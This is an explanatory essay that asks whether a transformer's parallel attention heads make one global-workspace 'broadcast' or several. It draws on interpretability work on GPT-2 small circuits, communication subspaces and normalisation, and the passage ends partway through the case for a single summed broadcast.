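# Do a transformer's attention heads make many broadcasts or one?

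## What a broadcast is, and how attention heads write to a shared vector

Global workspace theory is a psychological theory of conscious access. It is meant to explain why people can report and reason about some of the information in their brains, while their brains process most of it without their noticing. Bernard Baars set out the theory in *A Cognitive Theory of Consciousness* (1988), proposing that information becomes conscious when a shared store of limited capacity broadcasts it to many specialised processes at once.

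A transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's large language models, also has many parts that exchange information through something they share. In each layer, units called attention heads work side by side, and the layer adds their results into one vector. Comparing the two raises the question of whether a dozen heads writing to the same vector in the same step make a dozen broadcasts or one, or whether the head is the wrong thing to count.

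### The workspace and its broadcasts

*Global Workspace Theory (GWT) and Prefrontal Cortex* (2021) gives the theory's founding question as how a serial, narrow stream of consciousness could emerge from a brain that is parallel, mostly unconscious and enormous in capacity. Baars took his answer from artificial intelligence, where programmers had let specialised programs cooperate on a problem through a common memory.

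The University at Buffalo's *Baars (1988) quotes* (2009) reproduces Baars's core statement that unconscious specialists "compete or cooperate" for access to the workspace, and one that gets in can broadcast to all the others "that can understand the message". A broadcast can therefore be "global" without every process using every message. Baars compares the workspace to a classroom blackboard and to a television station. These comparisons suggest different counts, because a blackboard can hold several people's notes at once while a station with one channel sends out one programme, but he does not use them for counting.

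In the minimal version of the theory given by Baars and Franklin (2003), the brain is a collection of specialised networks, and a fleeting memory sends its focal contents to many of them. The same memory can also integrate many competing and cooperating inputs, so a workspace can have different numbers of inputs and outputs. James Newman, of the Colorado Neurological Institute, describes coalitions of processors that compete until one dominates the workspace. The members of the winning coalition then create a single "global message", which is broadcast, so one broadcast can have several senders. Dehaene (2026), lecturing at the Collège de France, likewise allowed only one coalition at a time to send its outputs to the workspace.

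The version that neuroscientists test comes from Dehaene, Kerszberg and Changeux (1998), in *A neuronal model of a global workspace in effortful cognitive tasks*. They divide the brain into two computational spaces. One is a set of specialised processors for perception, movement, memory, evaluation and attention. The other is the workspace, a network of neurons spread over many areas, whose long-range connections link the processors. Signals from the workspace back to the processors amplify some inputs and extinguish others, so only a subset enters the workspace at any moment. Several representations can coexist in the processors, but the workspace neurons connect so densely that only one workspace representation can be active at a time.

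Their computer simulation illustrates what such a representation does. It used the Stroop task, in which a person must name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. The network had four input units for the words, four for the inks and four for the spoken names, plus a patchily connected workspace. Neither naming a plain colour nor reading the word needed workspace activity, because direct connections were enough. When the task switched to naming the ink against the word, the network made a run of errors, then went through about thirty trials of varying workspace patterns before it settled on a stable one. That pattern amplified the colour units and suppressed the word units, so one content acted on several processors at once and affected each differently.

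Dehaene and Naccache (2001) added two points that matter for the comparison with transformers. First, information in a processor becomes conscious only if the brain amplifies the processor's activity and sustains it long enough for many other processes to reach it. Second, mobilisation makes the information available to those processes in its original format, without copying it to an inner stage for an audience. The workspace serves as a common "communication protocol".

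The theory also describes how content enters the workspace. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) write in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that entry appears in the brain as ignition, a sudden, self-amplifying jump to a sustained and widespread state about 250 milliseconds after the stimulus. They name limited capacity as a second signature, which explains why people absorbed in one task can fail to see a person in a gorilla suit. Some formal versions of the theory build in this limit. In the Conscious Turing Machine, as *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) describes it, the workspace is a short-term memory that holds exactly one chunk at a time.

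All these accounts agree that a broadcast makes one content available to many different consuming processes at once. This shared definition is fairly thin, and both "one content" and "many processes" will complicate counting broadcasts.

### How one attention head writes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position in the sequence, the model keeps a vector, a list of numbers, called the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and researchers still use as a standard model to study, this vector has 768 dimensions. The model has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that works on each position separately. Each head and each MLP computes an update from the residual stream and adds it back.

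*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and every layer communicates through it. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a proposition that the residual stream is the only channel between components across layers and positions, and that its state at any layer is the starting vector plus every update so far. A component "reads" when it multiplies the vector by a matrix of learned weights, and "writes" when it adds its result to the vector.

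An attention head is the component that moves information between positions. The residual stream at position $j$ is a row of 768 numbers, $x_j$. Head $h$ computes its update for position $i$ in three steps.

First it computes how much weight to put on each position up to and including $i$. It compares a query, made from $x_i$, with a key made from each $x_j$:

$$A_h(i,j) = \mathrm{softmax}_{j \le i}\left(\frac{(x_i W_Q^h)(x_j W_K^h)^\top}{\sqrt{64}}\right)$$

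The softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. These weights are the head's attention pattern.

Next it takes a value from each position, again by a learned matrix, and forms the weighted sum:

$$z_h = \sum_j A_h(i,j)\, x_j W_V^h$$

The vector $z_h$ is the content that the head has gathered for position $i$. In GPT-2 small, $W_V^h$ has 768 rows and 64 columns, so $z_h$ has only 64 numbers.

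Finally it multiplies $z_h$ by an output matrix $W_O^h$, with 64 rows and 768 columns, which turns the result back into a vector of the residual stream's size. The model adds $z_h W_O^h$ to $x_i$. (These formulas leave out bias terms and the normalisation that rescales the vector before each read.)

Elhage and colleagues regroup the four matrices into two pairs. The QK circuit, $W_Q^h (W_K^h)^\top$, determines which positions the head attends to. The OV circuit, $W_V^h W_O^h$, determines what the head copies from those positions and which directions of the residual stream it writes to. The split is exact for a given attention pattern. If we record every attention pattern in one run of an attention-only model and hold the patterns fixed in a second run, the output is a linear function of the input tokens.

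The split also causes visible errors, because a head cannot make what it copies depend on where the copy goes. Elhage and colleagues found that if a single head in a one-layer model raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

Everything the head moves passes through 64 numbers, so the OV circuit can read at most 64 independent directions out of 768 and write to at most 64. The directions it reads span the read subspace for the content it moves (queries and keys have small read subspaces of their own), and the directions it writes to span its write subspace. A head therefore reads only part of any residual stream vector and writes to only part of one.

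### Joining the heads and adding them are the same operation

Textbooks usually present a whole attention layer differently. The formula in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) is the standard one: lay the results of all the heads end to end, then multiply the long row by one big output matrix,

$$[z_1, z_2, \ldots, z_{12}]\, W_O$$

At first glance, a single matrix seems to mix the twelve heads' results into one output. Elhage and colleagues instead describe the heads as independent units, each adding its own output to the stream. If these were two different mechanisms, the choice between them might settle how many broadcasts there are.

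They are one mechanism. The joined row has $12 \times 64 = 768$ entries, so $W_O$ has 768 rows. Cut $W_O$ into twelve blocks of 64 rows and call them $W_O^1$ to $W_O^{12}$. In a matrix product, the first 64 entries of the row meet only the first 64 rows of the matrix, the next 64 entries meet only the next 64 rows, and so on. Hence

$$[z_1, \ldots, z_{12}] \begin{bmatrix} W_O^1 \\ \vdots \\ W_O^{12} \end{bmatrix} = z_1 W_O^1 + \cdots + z_{12} W_O^{12} = \sum_h z_h W_O^h$$

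As a toy example, suppose two heads each gather a single number, $z_1 = 2$ and $z_2 = 3$, and the residual stream has three dimensions. Let the two rows of $W_O$ be $(1, 0, 1)$ and $(0, 1, 1)$. Joining the numbers first and then multiplying gives $(2, 3)\,W_O = (2, 3, 5)$. Multiplying each number by its own row and adding the results gives the same vector, $(2, 0, 2) + (0, 3, 3) = (2, 3, 5)$. The first two coordinates each come from a single head, but the third is a sum, and we can't tell from the 5 alone how much each head contributed. Whether later components can undo such sums in a real model is a separate question.

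*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) gives the same equivalence and prefers the sum because it exposes each head's contribution. Elhage and colleagues add that programmers like the joined form because one large multiplication runs faster. Both preferences are practical. The formula cannot settle whether the heads make one broadcast or twelve, because the single matrix $W_O$ and the sum of twelve independent terms express the same arithmetic. Neither work draws this conclusion, but it follows from the equivalence.

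### Room in the vector

Each layer of GPT-2 small has twelve heads with 64 dimensions each, which add up to 768, exactly the width of the stream. In principle, the heads in one layer could write to twelve separate blocks of directions with no overlap, but nothing in the architecture makes them do so. The vector also already has content when they write to it. Across the model's 12 layers, 9,216 dimensions of head output share the stream's 768 dimensions, not counting the MLPs. Elhage and colleagues make the same point with a 50-layer model, in which the layers below the midpoint have about a hundred times as many MLP neurons as the stream has dimensions, and the layers above it have as many again.

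Models seem to use superposition to store more features than they have dimensions. A feature is a property that the model represents, and it corresponds to a direction in the vector space. A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at exact right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. Features stored in these nearly perpendicular directions interfere with one another only a little, as long as only a few are active at once. Dehaene and Naccache use the same reasoning in their 2026 commentary when they say that sparse concepts can share dimensions without interference. For counting broadcasts, this means that two contents can occupy the same dimensions and still differ in direction.

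### Two routes to a reader

Suppose a head in layer 3 of GPT-2 small has written something at position $i$. The content stays in that position's vector unless a later component writes its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons do this. Other components can read the content in two ways.

One route stays at the same position. The MLPs in layer 3 and the nine layers after it all take the vector at $i$ as input, and later heads use it to form their queries for that position.

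The other route runs from position $i$ to later positions. A head in layers 4 to 12 that is working on a later position can attend to $i$ and carry part of what it finds there to that position. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes the kind of link that both routes depend on, in which a first-layer head writes its output into the residual stream and a second-layer head reads it, then writes something further for the layers above. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) distinguishes the two routes, describing the residual stream as hosting a single evolving vector and "attention streams", one per head, as point-to-point links between positions.

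Delivery by the sideways route depends on more conditions. The later head has to put appreciable weight on position $i$, and even then it reads only the part of the content that lies in its read subspace. Earlier positions never receive the content, because heads attend only to their own and earlier positions. The other heads of layer 3 can't read it either, since all twelve read the vector before any of them has written to it. That leaves 108 later heads, ten MLPs and the final step that turns the vector into a prediction as the components that can read it. How many of them use any given content is an empirical question.

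The heads write at every position in the sequence, but their outputs for different positions go into different vectors and are not added together. The question of whether they make many broadcasts or one arises only where several outputs are added to the same vector. From here on, we therefore consider a single receiving position and use "the heads" to mean the heads of one layer that write there. Their readers may be on either route.

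### Twelve, one, or neither

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes multi-head attention as several parallel memory reads whose results the layer then recombines. Readers will be inclined to count many broadcasts if they focus on the parallel reads, or one if they focus on the recombination.

On the first answer, there are several simultaneous broadcasts, because each head gathers its own content and writes it in its own few directions, where later components can read it separately. On the second, there is one broadcast, which the heads produce together, because later components receive only the sum of what the heads write. On the third, a broadcast is a content carried by a direction or set of directions, so the head is the wrong unit to count. Several heads may write one such content together, or it may be only part of what one head writes.

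Nobody seems to have argued this question in print. Millière and Buckner come closest in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), where they say that attention heads compress information into subspaces of the residual stream that are globally available to later layers within a single pass through the model. The plural "subspaces" suggests many broadcasts. But they make the remark to illustrate how hard it is to tell whether an architecture meets the criteria of a theory of consciousness, and they do not count the broadcasts.

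Most of the current argument is about whether transformers have a workspace at all. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) report a workspace, the "J-space", which they identify by directions in the residual stream and not by heads. They concede that a transformer has no obviously separable input processors and no recurrent loops. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) treats their result as a partial answer to the worry that transformers lack competition for a bottleneck. In *Working Memory or Global Workspace*, the blogger izaktait rejects the label. He argues that a workspace must select one packet at a time from competing sub-units and broadcast it back to them, and he thinks a standard transformer cannot do that.

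We can address the counting question before that dispute is settled, because it requires only the thin sense of broadcast, one content with many consumers. Doing so does mean assembling the three positions from work written for other purposes, mostly about how to take models apart or whether they might be conscious. This report labels any steps beyond what that work claimed as inferences.

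## The case for several simultaneous broadcasts

The argument for counting several broadcasts works like cable television, which sends dozens of stations down one wire. At any instant the wire has a single voltage, the sum of all the signals, and a receiver recovers one station by tuning to its frequency. In a transformer the residual stream would be the wire, and directions in the vector would do the job of frequencies. The argument has five steps:

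1. Each head writes to a small subspace of the residual stream.
2. The write subspaces of different heads can be disjoint, or nearly so.
3. A later component reads only some directions, so it can pick up what one head wrote and miss what another wrote.
4. One vector can therefore carry several messages at once.
5. A message that many different components can pick up is a broadcast, so heads that write several such messages in one step make several broadcasts.

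Elhage and colleagues supply the first four steps. They treat the heads as independent and additive and the stream as a communication channel, and they note that heads "can very easily write to completely disjoint subspaces and not interact". Layers can then send different information to different layers by storing it in different subspaces. Step 5, the inference from channels to broadcasts, goes beyond their work. It is also the weakest step, because a channel here is a set of directions that one component writes to and another reads from, and it may have only one reader.

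Step 3 rests on a little algebra. Suppose heads 1 and 2 write to the same position, and a later head takes its values from that position with a matrix $W_V'$. The later head gets

$$(z_1 W_O^1 + z_2 W_O^2)\,W_V' = z_1\,(W_O^1 W_V') + z_2\,(W_O^2 W_V')$$

Elhage and colleagues call products such as $W_O^1 W_V'$ virtual weights, because they act like direct connections between components that may be many layers apart. If all the directions head 2 writes to are at right angles to all the directions the later head reads, then $W_O^2 W_V'$ is zero and the later head receives only head 1's content. In the earlier toy example, two heads wrote $(2, 0, 2)$ and $(0, 3, 3)$, which added up to $(2, 3, 5)$. A component that reads only the first coordinate gets 2 from the first head, one that reads only the second gets 3 from the second head, and one that reads only the third gets 5, a mixture of both.

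The architecture guarantees step 1. Steps 2 and 3 are only about what heads could do, so we need evidence about what trained heads actually do.

### One sentence through GPT-2 small

The best-studied example is in *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which explains how GPT-2 small finishes a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model ranked the indirect object above the repeated name 99.3% of the time and gave it an average probability of 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% in its own run. This need not conflict with the 99.3% figure, since a model can rank "Mary" above "John" and still rank some other word first.

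Wang and colleagues found the heads responsible using a method they call path patching. They ran the model on a sentence, but along one path from one head to one later component, they replaced the head's output with its output for a sentence with three unrelated names. If the model's preference for "Mary" fell, that path mattered. They worked backwards from the prediction and arrived at a circuit of 26 heads.

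The circuit starts processing the repeated name at the second "John". Duplicate-token heads at this position attend to the first "John" and write a signal into the local residual stream that the name is a repeat and where it appeared before. Two induction heads do the same thing less directly. An earlier head records at "went", the word after the first "John", which word came before it, and the induction heads use that information to attend to "went".

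The model must predict what follows the last word, "to". Four inhibition heads then attend from "to" back to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51. They read the duplicate signal there through their value matrices and write their own signal into the vector at "to". These heads are 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, where 7.9 means head 9 of layer 7, with layers and heads counted from 0.

Name-mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) compute their queries from the vector at "to", which now includes the inhibition signal. The signal lowers their attention to both occurrences of "John", so most of their attention goes to "Mary" (0.59 on average). They copy "Mary" into the vector at "to", and the final step turns that vector into the prediction.

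Wang and colleagues also found that the inhibition signal contains both the repeated name and the position where that name first appeared, and that the position has the larger effect. When they altered the position information in the output of the duplicate-token and induction heads, the model's preference for the right name fell at least 88% as far as it did when they patched the inhibition heads themselves. Changing the repeated name while keeping its position produced less than 8% of that fall. So the heads at the second "John" pass on the position of the first "John" and very little about the name itself.

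This is good evidence for step 3. By the time head 10.0 forms its query, heads 9.6 and 9.9 have added "Mary" to the vector at "to". The vector then holds both an inhibition signal, which the name movers' queries use, and a name, which the final prediction step uses.

The example is weaker evidence that heads in the same layer send different messages, which they must do to count as several simultaneous broadcasts. Heads 7.3 and 7.9 both write an inhibition signal, and heads 9.6 and 9.9 both write "Mary". Head 10.0 raises the score of the name it attends to and head 10.7 lowers it, but this looks more like two terms in one sum than two separate messages. The circuit is also incomplete. It recovers only 87% of the model's preference for the correct name, and Wang and colleagues found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the whole model very differently.

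### How narrow the channels are

Path patching shows which heads depend on which, but it doesn't show which directions carry the signals. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, looked for those directions in the weights. They started from the composition score, which Elhage and colleagues had introduced to measure how strongly one component's write directions line up with another's read directions:

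$$\mathrm{CS}(W_1, W_2) = \frac{\lVert W_1 W_2 \rVert_F}{\lVert W_1 \rVert_F \, \lVert W_2 \rVert_F}$$

$W_1$ is the earlier head's OV circuit, and $W_2$ is a matrix through which the later head reads. The double bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is 0 if the later head reads none of the directions the earlier head writes, and it cannot exceed 1.

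$W_2$ depends on whether the content enters the later head's queries, keys or values. The inhibition signal enters a name mover's query, so the link is query composition and $W_2$ is the name mover's QK circuit. The duplicate signal enters an inhibition head's values, so the link is value composition and $W_2$ is that head's OV circuit. In key composition, the content changes how strongly a later head attends to the position that holds it, as with the mark that lets induction heads find "went".

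On whole heads, the score was nearly useless. Pairs of heads that Wang and colleagues had shown to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs. Merullo and colleagues therefore split each head's matrix by singular value decomposition, which rewrites a matrix as a sum of very simple ones:

$$W = \sum_{k=1}^{64} s_k\, u_k v_k^\top$$

Each piece of an OV circuit reads one direction $u_k$ and writes one direction $v_k$, with strength $s_k$. Scoring one piece at a time made the links between heads stand out. One piece of head 8.6, when scored against name mover 9.9, was five standard deviations above the average for that head's pieces, and the other inhibition heads showed the same pattern. Duplicate-token head 3.0 used two pieces to reach the inhibition heads. The channels in this circuit are therefore one- or two-dimensional, within a 768-dimensional vector.

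A high score shows only that two sets of weights line up, so Merullo and colleagues tested whether the model uses the alignment. They defined an inhibition score as the name mover's attention to "Mary" minus its attention to the first "John". Deleting the top-scoring piece from a single inhibition head generally cut the inhibition score by 7 to 14%, although deleting it from head 7.3 did little. When they kept only the top-scoring pieces of the inhibition heads, the average inhibition score fell from 0.7 to 0.3. When they instead kept only the pieces with the largest strength $s_k$, it fell to 0.04. The name mover apparently uses a different direction from the one that an inhibition head writes most strongly.

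They also replaced the entire output of head 8.10 with some multiple of the direction that its top piece writes, on 200 sentences, half with "Mary" first and half with "John" first. Pushing the output one way along this direction turned the name mover's attention away from the name that came first, and pushing it the other way turned attention away from the name that came second, regardless of which name was the right answer. Random heads and unrelated pieces had no such effect.

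Experiments of this kind can mislead, because changing a subspace may alter behaviour by a route that the model doesn't normally use. As a check, Merullo and colleagues swapped only the channel's contents between nearly identical sentences. The swap removed 97.5% of the model's preference for the right name and switched the answer in 35% of cases. The corresponding figures were −8% and 0% for a baseline from earlier work, and 111.5% and 45.1% for a direction optimised for this purpose. The channel looks like a main route for the signal, though probably not the only one.

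A channel this narrow can also fill up. In another task, the model saw a list of objects, then the same list shuffled with one object missing, and had to name the missing one. The inhibition heads' main directions together formed a three-dimensional space in which different regions made the name mover attend to different items. With nine or ten items, the regions became small and fragmented. Setting the channel to a suitable region by hand raised accuracy on three-item lists from 64% to 86%. The limit applies only to these three directions, not the other 765, which fits separate channels better than one shared store that fills up as a whole.

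The most direct evidence on the number of broadcasts comes from head 8.3, which is in the same layer as inhibition heads 8.6 and 8.10. One of its pieces aligns with the query of name mover 9.9 more strongly than any piece of any other earlier head. Deleting that piece changed the inhibition score by less than 0.01, so 8.3 isn't an inhibition head. Instead, it seems to mark words that would make a good continuation. About 35% of its attention went to "book" and similar nouns when the verb suited them ("I am reading"), against about 5% when it didn't. If this is right, two kinds of head in layer 8 can send the same name mover different signals, roughly one for words to skip and one for words that fit. But the evidence is weak, because adding the direction from 8.3 to the stream raised the name mover's attention to the marked word only from 9% to 12% on average, and the effect varied across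 examples.

The method also failed in one of its three test cases. No single piece stood out between previous-token head 4.11 and induction head 5.5, which interact by key composition.

### Later results, and heads that share a reader

All of this comes from work on small models published in 2022 and 2024. More recent work has revisited both the measure and the models. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, argue that the composition score gives too much weight to the few directions in which a matrix is strongest. Their alternative ignores strength and compares whole subspaces. It finds the closest pair of directions, one from each subspace, then the closest pair at right angles to those, and so on, and adds up the squared cosines of the angles:

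$$\mathrm{PK} = \sum_{k=1}^{64} \cos^2 \theta_k$$

The result ranges from 0 for subspaces at right angles to 64 for identical ones. For two random subspaces of this size in GPT-2 small, it would average $64 \times 64 / 768 \approx 5.3$.

With this measure, previous-token heads such as 4.11 do score highly against induction heads. One explanation is that key composition uses a channel spread over many directions, so no single piece dominates. Another is that the older score's weighting hid the link. Yamagiwa and colleagues also found that the two measures agree well across all pairs of heads (rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89) but hardly at all among the pairs that either measure puts in its top 3% (−0.25 to 0.19). Any list of a model's strongest channels therefore depends heavily on the measure used, and this caution applies to whole-model maps such as *The Communication Map of a Transformer*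 (2026).

Narrow channels also appear in larger models. *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (2025) studied heads in Llama-70B that pick out the list items that meet a condition. A small set of query-key directions in these heads carried the condition, scoring 0.766 on a test of causal effect and 0.752 on data unlike those used to find them. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) goes further and treats each head as a set of gated channels. Content passes between two tokens only when they activate a matching pair of query-key directions and also a direction that the head copies from.

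Llama-70B differs from GPT-2 small in a way that affects step 3. Like many current models it uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one key matrix and one value matrix, mainly to save memory while generating text. Each head keeps its own query matrix and its own output matrix. In Llama-70B, the 64 heads of a layer share eight pairs of key and value matrices, so each pair serves eight heads. For a head $h$ in group $g$, the output at position $i$ is

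$$\sum_j A_h(i,j)\, x_j W_V^{g}\, W_O^h$$

The eight heads in each group now share a value matrix, so they all copy content from the same 128 directions, out of 8,192 in the stream. Each head still writes what it copies through its own output matrix.

Some consequences follow from the formula alone. Steps 1 and 2 still hold, because each head keeps its own write subspace. The idea that each head reads separately holds only partly. An earlier head can no longer write something that only one member of a group can copy, because any member that attends to that position copies it too. Every head in the group would therefore have access to a signal that enters through values, like the duplicate signal in GPT-2 small, but a signal that enters through queries, like the inhibition signal, could still be directed at a single head.

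Sharing can also make two heads carry the same content. If heads 1 and 2 of a group have the same attention pattern on some input, they gather the same vector $z$, and their joint output is

$$z W_O^1 + z W_O^2 = z\,(W_O^1 + W_O^2)$$

This is what one head with the output matrix $W_O^1 + W_O^2$ would write, so counting heads gives two messages when there is only one content. When their patterns differ, the same two heads can gather different contents, so the number of messages can change between inputs even though the weights are fixed. Grouped-query attention thus makes it harder to argue that every head has its own message, but it also gives some messages more potential readers, which step 5 requires.

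### Channels in the visual cortex, and an objection

Neuroscientists have found similar channels between areas of the brain. For *Cortical areas interact through a communication subspace*, Semedo, Zandvakili and colleagues (2019) recorded from many neurons at once in V1 and V2, two closely connected visual areas of anaesthetised macaques. The thesis behind the paper, Semedo's *Inter-area communication in the brain* (2018), describes the design. The team showed gratings in eight orientations over five recording sessions, which made 40 data sets. They subtracted the average response to each grating, leaving only the fluctuations from one presentation to the next. Then they measured how well the fluctuations of one group of V1 neurons predicted those of V2 and those of a second V1 group with the same number of neurons and similar firing rates.

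The predictions worked about equally well, accounting for 15.2% of the variability in V2 and 12.9% in the second V1 group. But predicting V2 took only 2.2 dimensions of V1 activity on average, against 3.5 for the V1 group. V2's own activity varied along more dimensions than the V1 group's (5.0 against 3.7), so V2 was not simply the less complex target. Semedo calls the V1 dimensions that don't predict V2 "private". He also found that V1's largest shared fluctuations were not the best predictors of V2. Similarly, the inhibition heads' strongest directions matter little to the name mover.

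These are correlations, and a regression cannot show that V2 reads anything. In *Dynamic causal communication channels between neocortical areas*, Javadzadeh and Hofer (2022) tested cause and effect by briefly silencing one visual area in mice while recording from another. Each area affected the other, but the set of affected neurons changed within a tenth of a second. This weakens the parallel with transformers, because a trained head's read and write directions stay fixed. In *Feedforward and feedback interactions between visual cortical areas*, Semedo, Jasper and colleagues (2022) found that signals going up the visual hierarchy and signals coming back down use different patterns of activity, which is closer to step 4.

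However, the neuroscientists proposed these subspaces as a mechanism for selective routing, which is the opposite of global broadcast. Byron Yu, who co-led the 2019 study, suggests in Simons Foundation's *Brain Areas May Use "Subspace" Communication to Talk to One Another* (2019) that the brain could have "a different communication subspace for each downstream area", which would let it send colour to one place and movement to another. If the analogy holds, better evidence for separate channels in a transformer is evidence against calling them broadcasts. The communication subspaces also still work in anaesthetised monkeys, which should have no conscious broadcast according to global workspace theory.

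The thin sense of broadcast (one content, many different consumers) doesn't require consciousness, so the anaesthesia matters less than it may seem. The best reply to the routing objection is that the width of a channel doesn't determine how many readers it has. A subspace limits what gets out of a population of neurons, but several areas could still pick up the same few dimensions. An experiment that records only V2 as the receiving area cannot show whether they do. The review *Multiregion neuronal activity* combines routing with broadcast, saying that neurons that project to another area usually fire in patterns that cancel out there, except when they are "actively broadcasting information". In a transformer, too, any later component whose weights line up with a channel can read it, even if training shaped that channel for a different reader.

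This reply shows that a channel can be a broadcast, but the channels in the GPT-2 circuit don't yet qualify. At least three heads read the inhibition signal, the name movers 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, but all three use it for the same job, and Baars's specialists were supposed to differ from one another.

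## The case for one summed broadcast

The model adds the heads' outputs together before any later component reads a position's vector. A later head therefore receives a vector containing the sum of what heads 7.3 and 7.9 wrote, with no label to show which head wrote which part. Every later component also starts from the same whole vector, even if it uses only a few of its directions. If a broadcast is whatever the system makes available to many consumers at once, then the sum is the broadcast, and the layer makes one per position.

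To put this in symbols, let $x$ be the vector before the layer's heads write and $u_h = z_h W_O^h$ the output of head $h$. Everything later depends on

$$x + u_1 + u_2 + \cdots + u_{12}$$

Suppose head 1 had added an extra vector $v$ to its output and head 2 had subtracted $v$ from its own. The sum would be the same, so every later component would behave identically. If each head makes its own broadcast, then two broadcasts changed in a way that no later component could detect, which is an odd thing to say about a broadcast. Each head can write only to a narrow subspace, which rules out many swaps of this kind and affects whether later components can separate the heads' outputs.

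Moving from "one vector" to "one broadcast" is an inference, as is the opposing side's move from channels to many broadcasts. The inference would be weak if the sum were only bookkeeping and each reader in practice received its own sender's content unchanged. There are three reasons to think the sum matters more than that.

### Outputs that reinforce or cancel

If two heads each write +1 along the same direction, later components receive +2, exactly as if one head had written +2. If one head writes +1 and the other −1, the writes cancel and later components receive nothing from them, although counting by head would give two messages.

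GPT-2 small does something close to this when head 10.0 raises the score of "Mary" and head 10.7 lowers it. Later components get the difference. The cancellation is only partial, and "Mary" remains the top prediction.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, worked out what head 10.7 does in ordinary text. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict a second "love". Head 10.7 attends back to the first "love" and writes an output that lowers the score for "love", which makes "war" more likely. The mechanism is visible in the weights. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to the token puts it among the ten tokens whose scores the head lowers most. For 95.7%, a query made from a prediction of the token matches that token better than any other. When the researchers deleted everything head 10.7 does except this suppression, 76.9% of its effect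 on the model's predictions remained.

The head computes its query from the summed vector, so the query reflects how strongly that vector predicts "love", but not how many earlier components contributed to the prediction, or which ones. Head 11.10, a second suppressor one layer later, gives a further hint, because it seems to respond to what remains after 10.7's subtraction. Once 10.7 has pushed a token down, 11.10 has less left to suppress, and when the researchers removed 10.7, 11.10 often made up for it.

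The direction that raises the predicted token's score, however, explains only part of how the name movers influence the suppressing heads, so 10.7 must also read other directions that the name movers write to. Those directions hold sums too, but the head evidently does more than check the model's current top prediction.

Cancellation may be very common. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) describes thousands of sources that cancel within the signed sum behind a prediction. According to *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026), Oskin also found that, across 18 models, the contributions opposing the predicted token were a median of seven times as large as those supporting it.

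Whole layers also partly cancel each other. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine similarity between what each layer adds to the stream and what the next layer adds. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for those at right angles and −1 for opposites. In five of seven model families, neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2, so each layer partly undid the one before it. GPT-2 was one of the two exceptions. When the researchers scaled up one layer's contribution, the next layer's opposition to it grew almost linearly.

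Patrawala and colleagues point out that a layer's input is the sum of everything written so far, so it is unclear how the layer could isolate its predecessor's contribution and subtract some of it. They prefer a simpler account, in which a layer writes several candidate features and the next layer removes those that don't fit the context. They did not test this account directly, but they looked at how the next layer responds to the fifty directions in which its predecessor's contribution was strongest. Together, these directions accounted for at least 15% of that contribution's variance. The next layer reversed many of them almost completely and strengthened others by about half.

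This is good evidence for anonymity, since the next layer can apparently work by sorting directions, without information about which component wrote each one. But it fits poorly with the conclusion that the sum is one message, because a layer that deletes one part of the vector and boosts another is not treating it as a single item. The result also concerns whole layers, and MLPs seem to do most of the reversing, so we can learn little from it about heads that write in parallel.

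### A volume control that every head can turn

The second reason applies even when heads write in completely separate directions. Before a component reads the residual stream, the model rescales the whole vector. Elhage and colleagues mostly set this step aside because it can be folded into the neighbouring weights "up to a variable scaling", but that variable scaling matters to whether the heads make one broadcast or many.

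Many current models use a version called RMSNorm, which McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write out for a vector $z$ with $d$ entries. Leaving out its learned gains, it is

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(z) = \frac{z}{\sigma(z)}, \qquad \sigma(z) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} z_i^2}$$

Suppose a stream with four dimensions holds $(3, 4, 0, 0)$, and a later component reads only the first two coordinates. Here $\sigma = \sqrt{25/4} = 2.5$, so the component receives $(1.2, 1.6)$. If another head adds $(0, 0, 12, 0)$, its output is at right angles to everything the component reads, and the virtual weights between the two are zero. But $\sigma$ rises to $\sqrt{169/4} = 6.5$, so the component now receives about $(0.46, 0.62)$, which is 38% of the signal's former strength.

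If the component is a head that uses these numbers for its query, its attention pattern changes too. If its scores for two earlier positions were 2 and 0, the first position would get 88% of its attention. Multiplying both scores by 0.38 would reduce that to 68%. So a write that the head cannot read can still change the mixture of content it copies.

That means the channels aren't perfectly independent, but it doesn't merge them into one. The ratio of the two coordinates is still 3 to 4, so the reader still gets the same content, only weaker. The toy example also exaggerates the effect, because a single head in a real model rarely dominates the vector like this.

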